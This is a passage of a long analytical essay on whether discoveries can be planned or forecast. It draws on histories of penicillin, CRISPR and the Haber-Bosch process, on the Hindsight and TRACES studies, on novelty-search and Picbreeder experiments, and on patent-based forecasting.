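Alexander Fleming treated infected wounds in the First World War and saw antiseptics kill white blood cells as well as bacteria. After that, he was interested in gentler substances. In the early 1920s, a drop from his runny nose fell on a dish and dissolved some of the bacteria, which led him to lysozyme, a natural antibacterial enzyme. Yaqub suggests that this made him alert to what he saw later.

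In the summer of 1928, Fleming was studying how colonies of staphylococcus bacteria vary in appearance, for a chapter in a reference book. He came back from holiday in September to find mould on one of his dishes and the colonies near it dissolving. He named the active substance penicillin. In his 1929 paper he suggested that it might work as an antiseptic, but he gave more attention to its use in the laboratory, where it suppressed other bacteria in a culture so that he could grow the one then blamed for influenza. His assistants failed to purify it, and so did a team of chemists in London. For about ten years penicillin was mostly a laboratory aid.

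Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took up penicillin in Oxford in 1939. They had been working on the enzyme lysozyme, and Chain chose penicillin from a survey of antibacterial substances made by microbes, expecting it to be another enzyme. Both later said that they had started out of scientific interest and not to make a drug, although their funding applications mentioned medical uses. Yaqub warns that such applications are poor evidence of intentions, because people write what they think will secure the funding.

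The aim became medical on 25 May 1940, when Florey injected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave penicillin to four of them. Those four survived the night and the others died. In February 1941 the team treated a policeman, Albert Alexander, who improved for several days and then died because they ran out of the drug. The team now had a well-defined problem, which was how to make much more penicillin. Florey took the mould to the United States, where a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, grew it in a by-product of corn processing and searched for better strains. Companies learned to grow it in deep tanks. American penicillin output rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6,800 billion in 1945.

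One of the best strains came from a mouldy cantaloupe melon that Mary Hunt, a laboratory aide, found in a fruit market. The laboratory was collecting moulds to find better strains, though this discovery too gets described as a lucky accident. Yaqub says the strain was 3,000 times more potent than Fleming's. Other accounts give a much smaller figure for the natural mould and credit later gains to mutants that scientists produced with X-rays and ultraviolet light.

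Yaqub traces penicillin back through as many as eight accidents, beginning with the discovery that the bark of a Peruvian tree relieved fever. William Perkin was trying to synthesise quinine, the bark's active ingredient, when he made an artificial dye. Paul Ehrlich found that dyes stained some bacteria selectively, which gave him the idea that chemicals might kill them selectively. Separately, Robert Koch noticed coloured spots on a slice of old potato and learned to grow bacteria on solid surfaces instead of in flasks of broth.

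Some of these links are stronger than others. Fleming could not have seen a ring of dissolving colonies in a flask of broth, so his observation required solid cultures. The dyes only encouraged people to look for antibacterial drugs, and his dish would have looked the same if the dyes had never existed.

Antibiotics would probably have arrived soon even without Fleming's mouldy dish. In the late 1930s Selman Waksman's laboratory in New Jersey began systematically testing soil microbes for antibacterial effects, and in 1943 his student Albert Schatz isolated streptomycin, which works against tuberculosis. Fleming's accident determined which antibiotic came first and may have made antibiotics available several years earlier, during the Second World War.

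### Odd repeats in bacterial DNA

In 1987, Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues at Osaka University were sequencing a gene in the gut bacterium *E. coli* when they found an odd pattern next to it. A short piece of DNA appeared five times, with a different stretch of DNA between each copy and the next. They reported the repeats, now called CRISPR, and said they didn't know what the repeats were for.

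In 1993 Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student in Alicante who was studying how a microbe from salt ponds copes with changes in salt, reported similar repeats in its DNA. The microbe is only very distantly related to *E. coli*, so he suspected that the repeats did something important and spent the next decade studying them, with no application in mind. In 2003 he found that some of the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses that attack microbes, and that microbes with a match seemed to resist the virus. This suggested that the repeats were part of an immune system. Several journals rejected his paper before it came out in 2005, the same year two French groups independently reported such matches.

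The next advance came from Danisco, a food company that sold bacterial cultures for making yoghurt and cheese. Viruses could ruin a batch, so the company set out to develop hardier bacteria, and it succeeded. In 2007 its researchers showed that bacteria that survived an attack had stored pieces of the virus's DNA between the repeats in their own DNA, and that adding or removing a piece changed which viruses they could resist.

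Emmanuelle Charpentier was studying how small RNA molecules control the genes of a bacterium that causes throat infections. In 2011, her team found that one of these molecules was an essential part of the bacterium's immune system. In 2012, she, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues showed that the protein Cas9 cuts DNA where its sequence matches a piece of guide RNA, and proposed using Cas9 to edit genes. A group in Vilnius led by Virginijus Šikšnys independently showed that Cas9 could be programmed this way. By January 2013, several laboratories had used it to edit DNA in human cells.

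By then many biologists wanted to edit genes and some already could. The older tools required a new protein for every target, whereas Cas9 needs only a new piece of RNA, which is far cheaper to make. So the final step solved a known problem very well, and unsurprisingly, several groups were racing to take it.

People could foresee the application better as it got closer. In 1987, 25 years before it, nobody could have connected the repeats Ishino found with gene editing. In 2008, four years before it, Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that the bacterial immune system attacks DNA, and they correctly pointed out that a way of destroying chosen DNA sequences could be very useful outside bacteria.

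### Projects that reached their stated goal

In the early 1900s, farmers depended heavily on Chilean nitrate for fertiliser, and chemists wanted to make a substitute from the nitrogen in the air. In 1909, Fritz Haber's laboratory combined nitrogen with hydrogen to produce a small but steady flow of ammonia. Carl Bosch's team at the chemical company BASF had a factory making ammonia by 1913.

Much of what the Haber–Bosch process needed was already available. Companies could obtain nitrogen and hydrogen in bulk, and chemical theory predicted that high pressure would favour ammonia. The process still lacked a cheap catalyst and a reactor that could withstand hot hydrogen under pressure. Haber's best catalysts were osmium, which was extremely rare, and uranium. BASF's Alwin Mittasch and his assistants tried thousands of alternatives and found that a Swedish iron ore worked far better than pure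 iron because of its impurities. They then added similar impurities on purpose. This was serendipity in Merton's sense, although the project's final product never changed. Bosch found that hydrogen was making the steel brittle by removing its carbon, so he lined the reactor with soft iron.

When President Kennedy set the goal of landing on the Moon in May 1961, only one American had been to space, on a 15-minute flight. But engineers had been building large liquid-fuelled rockets for two decades, and work on the engine that would power the Moon rocket's first stage had begun in the 1950s. Engineers still had to solve hard problems, such as uneven burning that could shake the engine to pieces. They set off small bombs inside running engines and changed the design until the vibrations died away by themselves.

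Researchers on both projects could measure their progress. A chemist could see how much ammonia the process made, and an engineer could see whether the engine survived. The American "war on cancer" began without the prerequisites. When President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in 1971, some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976, but biologists did not yet know that damage to a cell's own genes drives most cancers. The US death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, kept rising until about 1991, though the research did lead to much better treatments for some cancers, especially in children.

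Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a stated goal is a good guide when people know roughly which pieces are missing and can test candidates quickly.

### Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s, two American government agencies traced a set of innovations back to see what kind of research had led to them, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

*Project Hindsight* (1969), by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covered 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment. Teams of specialists compared most of them with an earlier system that did a similar job, and traced whatever was new back to 710 "events", each a new idea and the first work to test it. About 61% of the events were aimed at the needs of a specific system.

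*Project Hindsight*, a 1967 article in *Science* by Sherwin and Isenson, reported that only 10% of the innovations behind an improved weapon had existed when engineers designed its predecessor 10 to 20 years earlier. A forecaster at that time would therefore have had to predict most of the innovations as well as the weapon. Sherwin and Isenson also reported that, of 710 research events, nearly 95% were motivated by a recognised defence need and only 0.3%, or about two, came from undirected science.

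The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) examined the events behind magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a way of trapping reactive molecules in solidified gas. About 70% of these events were "non-mission" research, which scientists did for the sake of knowledge. About 20% were research for a particular kind of application, and 10% were development.

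Part of the difference comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight counted only work done since the Second World War, a window of about 20 years, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. In TRACES, about 70% of the non-mission events and 38% of the mission-oriented ones happened more than 20 years before the innovation. Of 100 typical TRACES events, 70 were non-mission, 20 were mission-oriented and 10 were development. A 20-year limit would leave about 21 of the non-mission events, 12 of the mission-oriented ones and, if we assume they were all recent enough, all 10 development events. The non-mission share would fall from 70% to just under half.

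That is still far above 0.3%, so the window cannot fully explain the difference. The choice of cases probably matters at least as much. Hindsight looked for what a new missile had that an older one lacked, and so left out any science that both relied on. TRACES chose new kinds of things, two of which were tools for scientists. Hindsight also had stricter definitions, whereas each TRACES team classified events for itself.

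CRISPR shows how much the window can affect the result. In November 2023, Britain approved the first CRISPR gene-editing treatment, for sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder. A study with a 20-year window would include the yoghurt research and Charpentier and Doudna's work, but leave out Ishino's repeats and Mojica's first ten years of work on them.

Defenders of Hindsight point out that its events became rarer towards the start of the 20 years, so looking further back might not have added many. This is reasonable, but older events are also harder to find. The teams spent about three months on each system and relied partly on people's memories and old files.

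In *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, Lane (2023) accuses the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit Hindsight. The foundation had an interest in the result because it pays for basic research, but the Defense Department was also assessing its own spending.

The two studies contradict each other less than their headline figures suggest. Sherwin and Isenson said they did not question the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering also doubted that people who only wanted a smaller amplifier and knew nothing of the quantum theory of solids could have invented the transistor. Directed work supplied most of the recent improvements, but much of the older knowledge behind them came from undirected work. Neither study shows how long the innovations would have taken without either kind of research,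 because both counted events without examining whether another route existed.

Hindsight also found that planners can be wrong about prerequisites even for the next version of a weapon. In at least three cases, including the Lance missile, development began after mistaken assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed. About 41% of Lance's events came after development had started. The missile was still built because the missing knowledge was close enough to find during development.

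### Grants for one disease, patents for another

Tracing backwards from successes can't show what extra research money would produce. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) estimated this for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose institutes mostly specialise in particular diseases or organs.

The researchers used a quirk in how the NIH awards grants. Committees of scientists score applications, and the institutes fund them largely according to their rank within each committee. An application may fail because its committee received many strong applications that year, while an equally good one scored by another committee succeeds. As a result, some areas of research received more money than others partly by luck. The researchers checked whether drug and biotechnology companies filed more patents that built on research in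 the luckier areas.

An extra $10 million in grant funding led to between two and three additional patents. About half of those patents were for a different disease from the one the grant was meant to address. A forecaster who assumed that each grant would help only with its own disease would have missed about half of the benefit.

But a patent for a different disease isn't necessarily a surprise. A scientist with a cancer grant may study how cells divide, knowing that the answer could matter for other illnesses. The figure measures how much research is used beyond its official purpose, whether or not anyone foresaw those uses. The other half of the patents were for the intended disease, so choosing a target had some effect on where the benefits went.

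In an earlier study, published in *Science* in 2017, Danielle Li, Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat found that about 30% of NIH grants produced an article that a patent later cited, with no systematic difference between basic and applied grants. This suggests that both kinds of grant can lead to useful inventions, although a citation doesn't prove that the patent depended on the article.

### The accidents people remember

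We can't use famous stories to judge how often undirected research leads to important discoveries, because people choose which stories to tell after they know the outcome. Suppose that 1,000 scientists follow their curiosity and 10 make an important discovery, while 1,000 others pursue set goals and 100 succeed. If writers retell all 10 accidental discoveries but only 5 of the planned ones, readers will see twice as many accidental discoveries as planned ones, even though planned research succeeded ten times as often. These numbers are invented, but the bias is plausible. Fleming's mouldy dish, for example, is far better known than the engineers who worked out how to grow penicillin in tanks.

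Merton's files have an extreme version of this problem because he was collecting stories about serendipity. Friends and colleagues sent him examples, and one wrote that he did not know what was serendipitous about his own example. Yaqub required only that the examples be plausible, which is enough to sort them into types but not to estimate how common each type is.

Scientific papers can also understate the role of luck, because they usually leave out false starts and present the work as if it had followed a plan. Some scientists fear that admitting to luck will make them look less competent. Written records may therefore omit many small accidents, while popular histories exaggerate a few large ones.

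We can avoid some of this by watching research as it happens. *Theory and data interactions of the scientific mind* (Jonathan Fugelsang, Kevin Dunbar and colleagues, 2004) examines results that molecular biologists discussed at recorded laboratory meetings. More than half of about 400 results differed from what the scientists had predicted, and they usually suspected a mistake in their method first. Unexpected results are evidently routine, and very few of them can lead to anything like penicillin.

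Failed research can be useful too. The National Academies' *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) argues that scientists need to know about "dry wells", or dead ends, to recognise promising directions. Histories that work back from a successful invention rarely include these dead ends.

Another way to avoid the problem is to choose research before its outcome is known and then follow it forward. In 2003, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Evangelia Ntzani and John Ioannidis did this with 101 articles published in leading science journals between 1979 and 1983, each of which claimed a promising medical use for a new finding. About two decades after publication, five of the findings had led to a licensed treatment, and only one of those treatments was in wide use. There is no comparable count for research like Ishino's, where nobody claimed to see a use.

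## Experiments on searching with and without a goal

Computer scientists can run one search program many times, with a goal in some runs and without one in others, which historians can't do with a past search like the one for penicillin. The best-known experiments of this kind are by Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and their colleagues. In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman use them to argue that aiming at an ambitious goal often makes it harder to reach.

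They define an objective as a target that nobody has reached yet, with each step judged by how close it comes to that target. They think modest objectives work well. For example, a company that makes a good bicycle can sensibly aim for a lighter one, because the target is about one step away and progress is easy to measure.

Stanley and Lehman argue that ambitious objectives are different because the stepping stones usually don't resemble the target. Someone who judged every invention by its resemblance to a computer might have ignored vacuum tubes and kept improving the abacus. Listing the right stepping stones beforehand doesn't solve this, because a goal with a known route isn't very ambitious. They therefore recommend collecting whatever seems new or interesting and finding out where it leads.

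*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares the difficulty of searching with a goal to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which seems to make things worse. A problem like this is called deceptive, because the steps that seem to approach the target lead to a dead end. How far the paper's argument applies to technology depends on how many important problems are deceptive. Experiments on a few chosen problems can show what happens when a problem is deceptive, but not how common such problems are.

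### Pictures bred by taste

The idea grew out of Picbreeder, a website that Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe in *Picbreeder* as an online community for evolving and sharing images. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The program made random changes to the parents to produce 15 offspring, and the user chose again from those. Users could publish a picture they liked, and anyone else could continue breeding from it.

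Each picture came from a small neural network, a set of simple mathematical functions joined by connections of different strengths. Given a point's position, the network calculated how bright that point should be. Breeding changed the network rather than the picture itself, so one small change could alter the whole image. The program, called NEAT, started with very small networks and gradually added functions and connections.

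One line of descent led to a convincing picture of a skull after 74 generations. Woolley and Stanley (2011) report in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* that its ancestors included pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. The users who picked those ancestors liked them for their own sake and weren't trying to make a skull. In the book, Stanley recalls a similar experience of breeding from another user's picture of an alien face, whose eyes turned into the wheels of a car.

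Users who came looking for a particular picture, such as a butterfly, often found the site frustrating. Newcomers with no particular picture in mind frequently found something appealing within 10 to 30 generations, often by starting from other people's work. Their task was much easier, though, because they could stop at any of many appealing pictures.

### Rewarding whatever is new

People can't choose pictures hundreds of thousands of times under controlled conditions, so Lehman and Stanley replaced their taste with a formula. Their method, novelty search, scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from what the program has already seen:

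$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

- $x$ is the behaviour of the new candidate.
- $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$ are the $k$ most similar behaviours among the current candidates and an archive of earlier ones that were highly novel at the time.
- $\mathrm{dist}$ is a measure of how different two behaviours are, which the researcher has to choose.

The score $\rho(x)$ is therefore the candidate's average distance from its nearest neighbours. Candidates with high scores become the parents of the next generation.

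Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in a maze. A neural network steered each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal. They defined a robot's behaviour as the place where it finished, and the difference between two robots as the squared distance between those places. If $k$ is 3, a robot that finishes 1, 1 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours scores $(1+1+4)/3 = 2$, while one that finishes 10, 10 and 20 units away scores 200, even if it's further from the goal.

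They compared this with runs in which NEAT rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal and runs in which it chose parents at random. All other settings were the same. The table gives the number of runs that produced a robot able to reach the goal.

| Maze | Rewarding novelty | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
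| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

In the hard maze, the robots that finished nearest the goal were stuck in dead ends beside it. The search that rewarded closeness to the goal kept breeding from these robots, so it did no better than random selection. Novelty search escaped the dead ends because the first robot to reach one got a high score, but the hundredth got almost nothing. After that, only robots that were better at avoiding walls could reach somewhere new.

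In the hard maze with two outer walls missing, however, a robot could earn points indefinitely by wandering into the empty space in slightly different directions. Novelty search then succeeded only 5 times, compared with 2 for the goal-directed program, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Novelty search wasn't aiming for the goal in either maze, but the walls of the enclosed maze left few new places to go, so a forecaster could have predicted that the robots would eventually reach it. Whether discovery without a goal is predictable may likewise depend on how tightly nature limits what people can make.

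The choice of what counts as new also mattered. When Lehman and Stanley counted robots as similar if they finished at a similar distance from the goal, even in different parts of the maze, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. The original measure recorded where a robot finished, which is what matters in a maze. So although the program had no goal, its designers knew enough about the problem to choose a helpful kind of novelty. They didn't need to choose it very precisely, because recording 200 positions along each robot's route worked about as well as recording only where it finished.

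The researchers also tried novelty search on a simulated two-legged robot, which is a fairer test because they hadn't designed walking to be deceptive. A program that rewards distance may favour robots that fall forward as far as possible, which are a poor starting point for learning to walk. Over 50 runs, the best robots travelled an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds with novelty search and 2.9 metres when the program rewarded distance. This advantage is real but much smaller than the one in the hard maze.

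Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. It doesn't tend to refine the solutions it finds, so they suggest passing its most promising results to a search with an objective. They also report that when another researcher repeated the maze experiment, searches that rewarded only novelty found solutions fastest, but searches that rewarded both novelty and closeness to the goal found more exact ones.

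### Breeding the same pictures on purpose

Woolley and Stanley then tried to reproduce six pictures that Picbreeder users had made. They used the same program and the same kind of network, but a computer selected the parents by how closely they matched the target picture. They ran the search 20 times for each picture, with 150 candidates per generation and up to 30,000 generations per run.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful attempts out of 20 |
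|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

A failed attempt to produce the skull tested 4.5 million networks. The users whose choices led to the skull had seen about 1,100 pictures along that line of descent, but this count excludes everything that they and others bred without success.

Woolley and Stanley tested whether the program failed because it was bad at comparing pictures. They gave it the correct arrangement of functions for the simplest picture and let it adjust only the strengths of the five connections. It succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts. They also argue that a more accurate comparison would have made matters worse, because the early ancestors of the eye looked nothing like an eye and the program would have been even more likely to discard them.

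This is good evidence that resemblance to the target was a poor guide to the right stepping stones. It's much weaker evidence that having a goal was the problem, because the researchers chose the targets after users had found them. The Picbreeder users succeeded if they found any interesting picture, while the program had to find one particular skull. Similarly, somebody wins the lottery most weeks, but any particular player will almost certainly lose, whether or not they set out to win.

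Woolley and Stanley accept part of this. They say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch, and they suggest judging a search by whether it keeps producing interesting things. That may be a reasonable way to judge art or basic research, but it's less helpful to someone who needs a treatment for a particular disease. Picbreeder suggests that a forecaster may be able to predict that a community will keep making discoveries without being able to predict any particular one.

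### Two skulls that look the same

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) did reproduce the skull on purpose with another method, gradient descent, which is the standard way to train neural networks. This method calculates how a small change in each connection would affect the error, then adjusts all the connections to reduce it. The result was practically identical to the original picture.

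So the skull could be reached as a target, and Woolley and Stanley's failures were partly due to their method. But the researchers helped gradient descent a lot by giving it the correct brightness at every point and an arrangement of functions adapted from the Picbreeder network. Gradient descent failed when they used that network's original arrangement. An inventor doesn't start with a finished copy of the invention and a measurement of the error in every part.

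The two networks were very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, the symmetry of the skull appeared early in the calculation, and the same parts of the network drew both sides. Changing the strength of a single connection could open the mouth or make one eye wink. In the network trained by gradient descent, the picture hardly looked symmetrical until the final step. Changing one of its connections distorted the picture without producing anything recognisable.

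Kumar and his colleagues call the first kind of network "unified" and "factored", because it represents each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the other kind "fractured" and "entangled". They suspect that large AI models may be fractured and entangled even when they perform well, but the skull example can't establish that because it comes from what they call a toy domain. They also say they aren't claiming that Picbreeder is a better way to train networks.

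The Picbreeder network may have been tidier for reasons other than the lack of a goal. People selected its ancestors, and it grew from a much smaller network, whereas gradient descent worked on a full-sized one from the start. Woolley and Stanley's experiment helps separate these explanations because their networks also started small. Those that matched the two simplest targets still had about three times as many functions as the originals. This suggests that selecting for resemblance to a target causes some of the untidiness, perhaps because it rewards patching one part of the picture at a time.

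Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, investigated whether a network's internal structure affects what it can learn next. They repeatedly trained networks on a variation of part of a pattern and then back to the original, while checking what happened to the rest. The Picbreeder networks preserved the rest much better than networks trained from scratch to produce the same picture. The advantage depended on choosing variations that suited the network's structure, and too large a change could break that structure.

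They describe the result in terms of Kauffman's adjacent possible. Two networks can produce the same picture but have different useful pictures within easy reach. If technologies work the same way, a forecaster who knows only what a society can make might mispredict what it will make next, because that also depends on how its people understand and build what they have. This is only an analogy, since the experiments didn't involve real inventions.

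### Groups that see less of each other's work

Experiments with people avoid some of the problems of comparing inventors to a program that breeds networks. In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) studied whether inventors do better when they can see all their colleagues' work. They recruited 144 students in Montpellier to look for a cure for an imaginary virus by combining six ingredients on a computer. The best cures required two separate intermediate discoveries (*Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, Pacific Standard).

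The students worked in groups of six. In some groups, everyone could always see everyone else's results. Others consisted of three pairs that exchanged members twice, according to *Collective minds*, a review of research on social networks. No one in the fully connected groups found the most complex cures, while 58% of those in the partly connected groups did, according to ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016).

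This probably happened because people copied the best result they could see. If all six members followed the first success, the group pursued only one of the two necessary lines of work. If three pairs had each chosen a line independently and at random, with equal odds, both lines would have been pursued 75% of the time. Exchanging members between pairs could then bring the two discoveries together.

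The study had only 24 groups, and Derex and Boyd had designed the task so that diversity would help, much as the hard maze was designed so that a direct approach would work poorly. If the best cure had required one long line of work, sharing every result might have helped. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* also cites modelling in which groups with too few connections never combined their discoveries, so an intermediate number worked best.

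The students in both kinds of group knew they were looking for a cure. The experiment suggests that people who share an objective can do better by taking different routes to it, but it is not evidence that people do better without an objective. A funder could arrange for different routes by supporting several teams and not letting all of them copy the early leader.

### A faster wheel without a better theory

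In 2019, Derex and three other researchers published an experiment on whether people need to understand a device to improve it. Participants in Lille, most of them students, tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. They were arranged in 14 chains of five people. Each person had five tries, then passed their last two designs and the speeds of those designs to the next person in the chain.

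The first people in the chains finished with wheels that took about 29 seconds on average to roll down the track, and the fifth finished with wheels that took about 25 seconds. The fastest possible time was a little over 23 seconds. But people later in the chains were no better at predicting which of two wheels would be faster, and the average score stayed at about 4.5 out of 10.

In another 14 chains, people could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. This didn't make the wheels noticeably faster. A wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the centre and whether the wheel was unbalanced in a way that gave it a better start. Most of the theories were wrong or covered only one of these factors. People who inherited a theory about one factor mostly tried designs that fitted it, and learned less about the other. A mistaken or incomplete theory can therefore narrow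 a search much as a misleading objective does.

Even so, the wheel experiment supports setting modest objectives. Participants all had the same clear target, could measure progress within half a minute and earned more money for a faster wheel. The experiment shows how people can improve an existing device without foresight, but not how they would think of replacing the wheel with something else.

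Other researchers dispute how far the result applies to real technology. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* points out that sitting at a screen and adjusting a wheel is very different from making a bow, hunting with it and teaching someone else to do the same. The participants had also learned some physics at school. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* mentions a second study with the same basic design in which understanding did help people improve the device.

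Trial and error can achieve a great deal, but human inventors can also draw on an understanding of why a technique works, which may matter more when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people with this understanding can look for a substitute if the usual material runs out, while people who have merely copied the technique can be stuck. This is relevant to distant goals because reaching one usually requires a technology to work in untried conditions. In an experiment on basket-making, *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* likewise attributes people's success partly to their ability to reason about cause and effect.

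### What people make when nobody sets a target

Little Alchemy 2 is an online game in which players combine items to make new ones. For example, earth and water make mud. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and can make up to 720 items. The game is a small technology tree in which players can see the items they already have but not the ones they could make next. They don't have to aim for any particular item.

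Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, analysed the choices of 29,493 players. They studied empowerment, which in this game means the number of further combinations an item allows. Suppose a player can make one item that combines with 30 others or another that combines with two. Both are equally new, so a player who cares only about novelty has no reason to prefer either, but one who wants empowerment will choose the first.

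*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* reports that players tended to seek empowerment. Their behaviour was somewhere between novelty search, which treats every new object as equally valuable, and planning towards a particular distant object.

This counts against the strongest version of Stanley and Lehman's argument. People can sometimes guess that a stepping stone will be useful without knowing where it leads. An inventor in the 1880s might not have predicted the vacuum cleaner, but could reasonably have guessed that a small, cheap electric motor would have many uses.

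Such guesses are easier in the game than in real life. Its designers chose combinations that make sense to people, so a player can guess that a tool or a human being will combine with many other items. Physics and chemistry don't follow human associations in this way. In 1987, the CRISPR repeats in bacterial DNA would have seemed a poor choice to someone trying to maximise the number of future inventions. The result is better evidence about how people choose than about how often they would choose correctly in real life.

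### From mazes to inventors

Lehman and Stanley designed their mazes with dead ends near the goal, and the results depended heavily on how deceptive the maze was. In the medium maze, the program that rewarded closeness to the goal succeeded every time, though it took three times as many trials as novelty search. Many practical problems are probably even easier, such as BASF's search for an ammonia catalyst, where a higher yield did indicate progress.

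The losing program also couldn't plan or even detect that it was stuck. A person who walks into a dead end can turn round, although this means moving away from the goal for a while. A person with a map can do better by measuring distance along the corridors instead of through the walls. The program failed because it combined an objective with a bad measure of progress. If it had rewarded robots by distance along the corridors, the dead ends would no longer have scored well and it would probably have solved the hard maze much more often.

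Lehman and Stanley point out that the program had to produce a network that could steer the robot, not just find a route through the maze. But an engineer with a map of the maze could have trained the robots on a series of intermediate targets along the route. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that researchers sometimes do this, but object that it requires detailed knowledge of the problem.

Searching for novelty has a weakness too, which is that it can keep finding new things that are useless. The world outside the maze is much more like the version with missing walls, since there are countless new chemical compounds and machines that nobody would want. AI systems rewarded for encountering something unexpected have a similar weakness. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) describes the "noisy TV problem", in which random events that an AI system can't control distract it. For example, a screen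 full of static always shows something new, but the system can't learn anything useful from it.

Picbreeder avoided this problem because people made the choices. Kumar and colleagues note that the vast majority of pictures its networks can produce are uninterpretable blobs. Users could recognise a promising shape because they had a lifetime of experience with faces, animals and objects. That experience guided them even though they had no shared target. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that some users may also have had targets of their own. A real research programme without objectives would similarly depend on the judgement of the people in it, and a funder would have to decide whose judgement to trust.

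Stanley and Lehman answer the point about planning well by arguing that real inventors don't have a map either. A planner can measure distance along the corridors only if someone has already explored them. For a distant invention, the necessary knowledge may not exist, and some of the parts may not have been invented. Greater intelligence helps a planner use a map but doesn't provide one.

Even a good planner is likely to make a mistake over a long route. Suppose an inventor has an 80% chance of choosing each step correctly. She has a 64% chance of getting two steps right in a row, but only an 11% chance of getting ten right. This fits Stanley and Lehman's view that objectives work only when they are modest.

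If she can find out after each step whether it was right, however, she can repeat only the failed steps, and will need about 12 or 13 attempts on average to complete all ten. If she finds out only at the end, she will have to go through the whole sequence about nine times, which takes more than 90 steps. The length of the search therefore depends largely on how soon an inventor can recognise a mistake, and this varies from one technology to another. BASF's chemists found out quickly whether a step had worked, but nobody who saw Geissler's tube in 1857 could have tested whether it was a step towards the computer.

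A planner who doesn't know how to reach a goal can also explore. Someone who wants to cure a disease may fund research on cells without knowing which result will help, and change the plan when something unexpected turns up. Stanley and Lehman would approve of much of that research, but its purpose would still be to cure the disease. The experiments don't test this kind of planner, because their goal-directed programs couldn't set the goal aside for a while to gather information about the maze.

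## What technology forecasts get right and wrong

The National Academies define technology forecasting to include predicting an invention, its timing, its performance and how fast it spreads. Researchers can test a method on each of these by scoring old forecasts against what happened. They can also use hindcasting, which means giving the method only the earlier part of a historical record and checking whether it predicts the rest.

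### Counting combinations in patents

Patent examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new. The US code 505/160, for example, covers measuring or testing with superconductors that work above 30 kelvin. When two codes first appear together on a patent, researchers can count this as a new combination. This gives them a dated event to predict, which stories of individual inventions rarely provide.

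In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues studied the technology codes that the US Patent Office uses to classify inventions, covering patents from 1790 to 2010. Of these patents, 77% had at least two codes. Nearly half of patents had only one code in the 19th century, but that share has since fallen to about 12%. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, while new combinations of codes kept pace with the number of patents. Throughout the period, about 60% of new patents had a combination that no earlier patent had.

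Because this share has been so stable, someone who knew that the patent office would grant 100,000 patents could predict about 60,000 new combinations, but not which ones. The mathematical models of recombination have the same limit. The system has about 161,000 codes, which make nearly 13 billion possible pairs.

The 60% also overstates how often two technologies are combined for the first time. Youn and colleagues treat the whole set of codes on a patent as one combination, so a patent with codes A, B and C counts as new even if every pair of those codes has appeared together before. And when examiners create a new code, they add it to all the older patents it fits. This keeps the record consistent, but it describes 19th-century inventions partly in terms that nobody had at the time, so a forecaster in 1880 would have had a different list of codes to work with.

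### Predicting which technologies will combine

Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, tried to predict which pairs of technologies would be combined, using about 1.3 million patents from the European Patent Bulletin. They reasoned that patents on two technologies start to use similar language before anyone combines the technologies. For example, lawnmower patents might start to discuss charging times and weight, as battery patents do, some years before anyone patents a battery-powered lawnmower.

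A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. Fenoaltea and colleagues trained a small model, TechToken, to treat 7,200 patent codes as extra words. Each code gets a separate list for every patent it appears on, because the same technology can mean different things in different fields. To compare two codes, the researchers score the similarity between every use of one and every use of the other, then average the top 1% of the scores. A high average means people use the two technologies in similar contexts at least some of the time.

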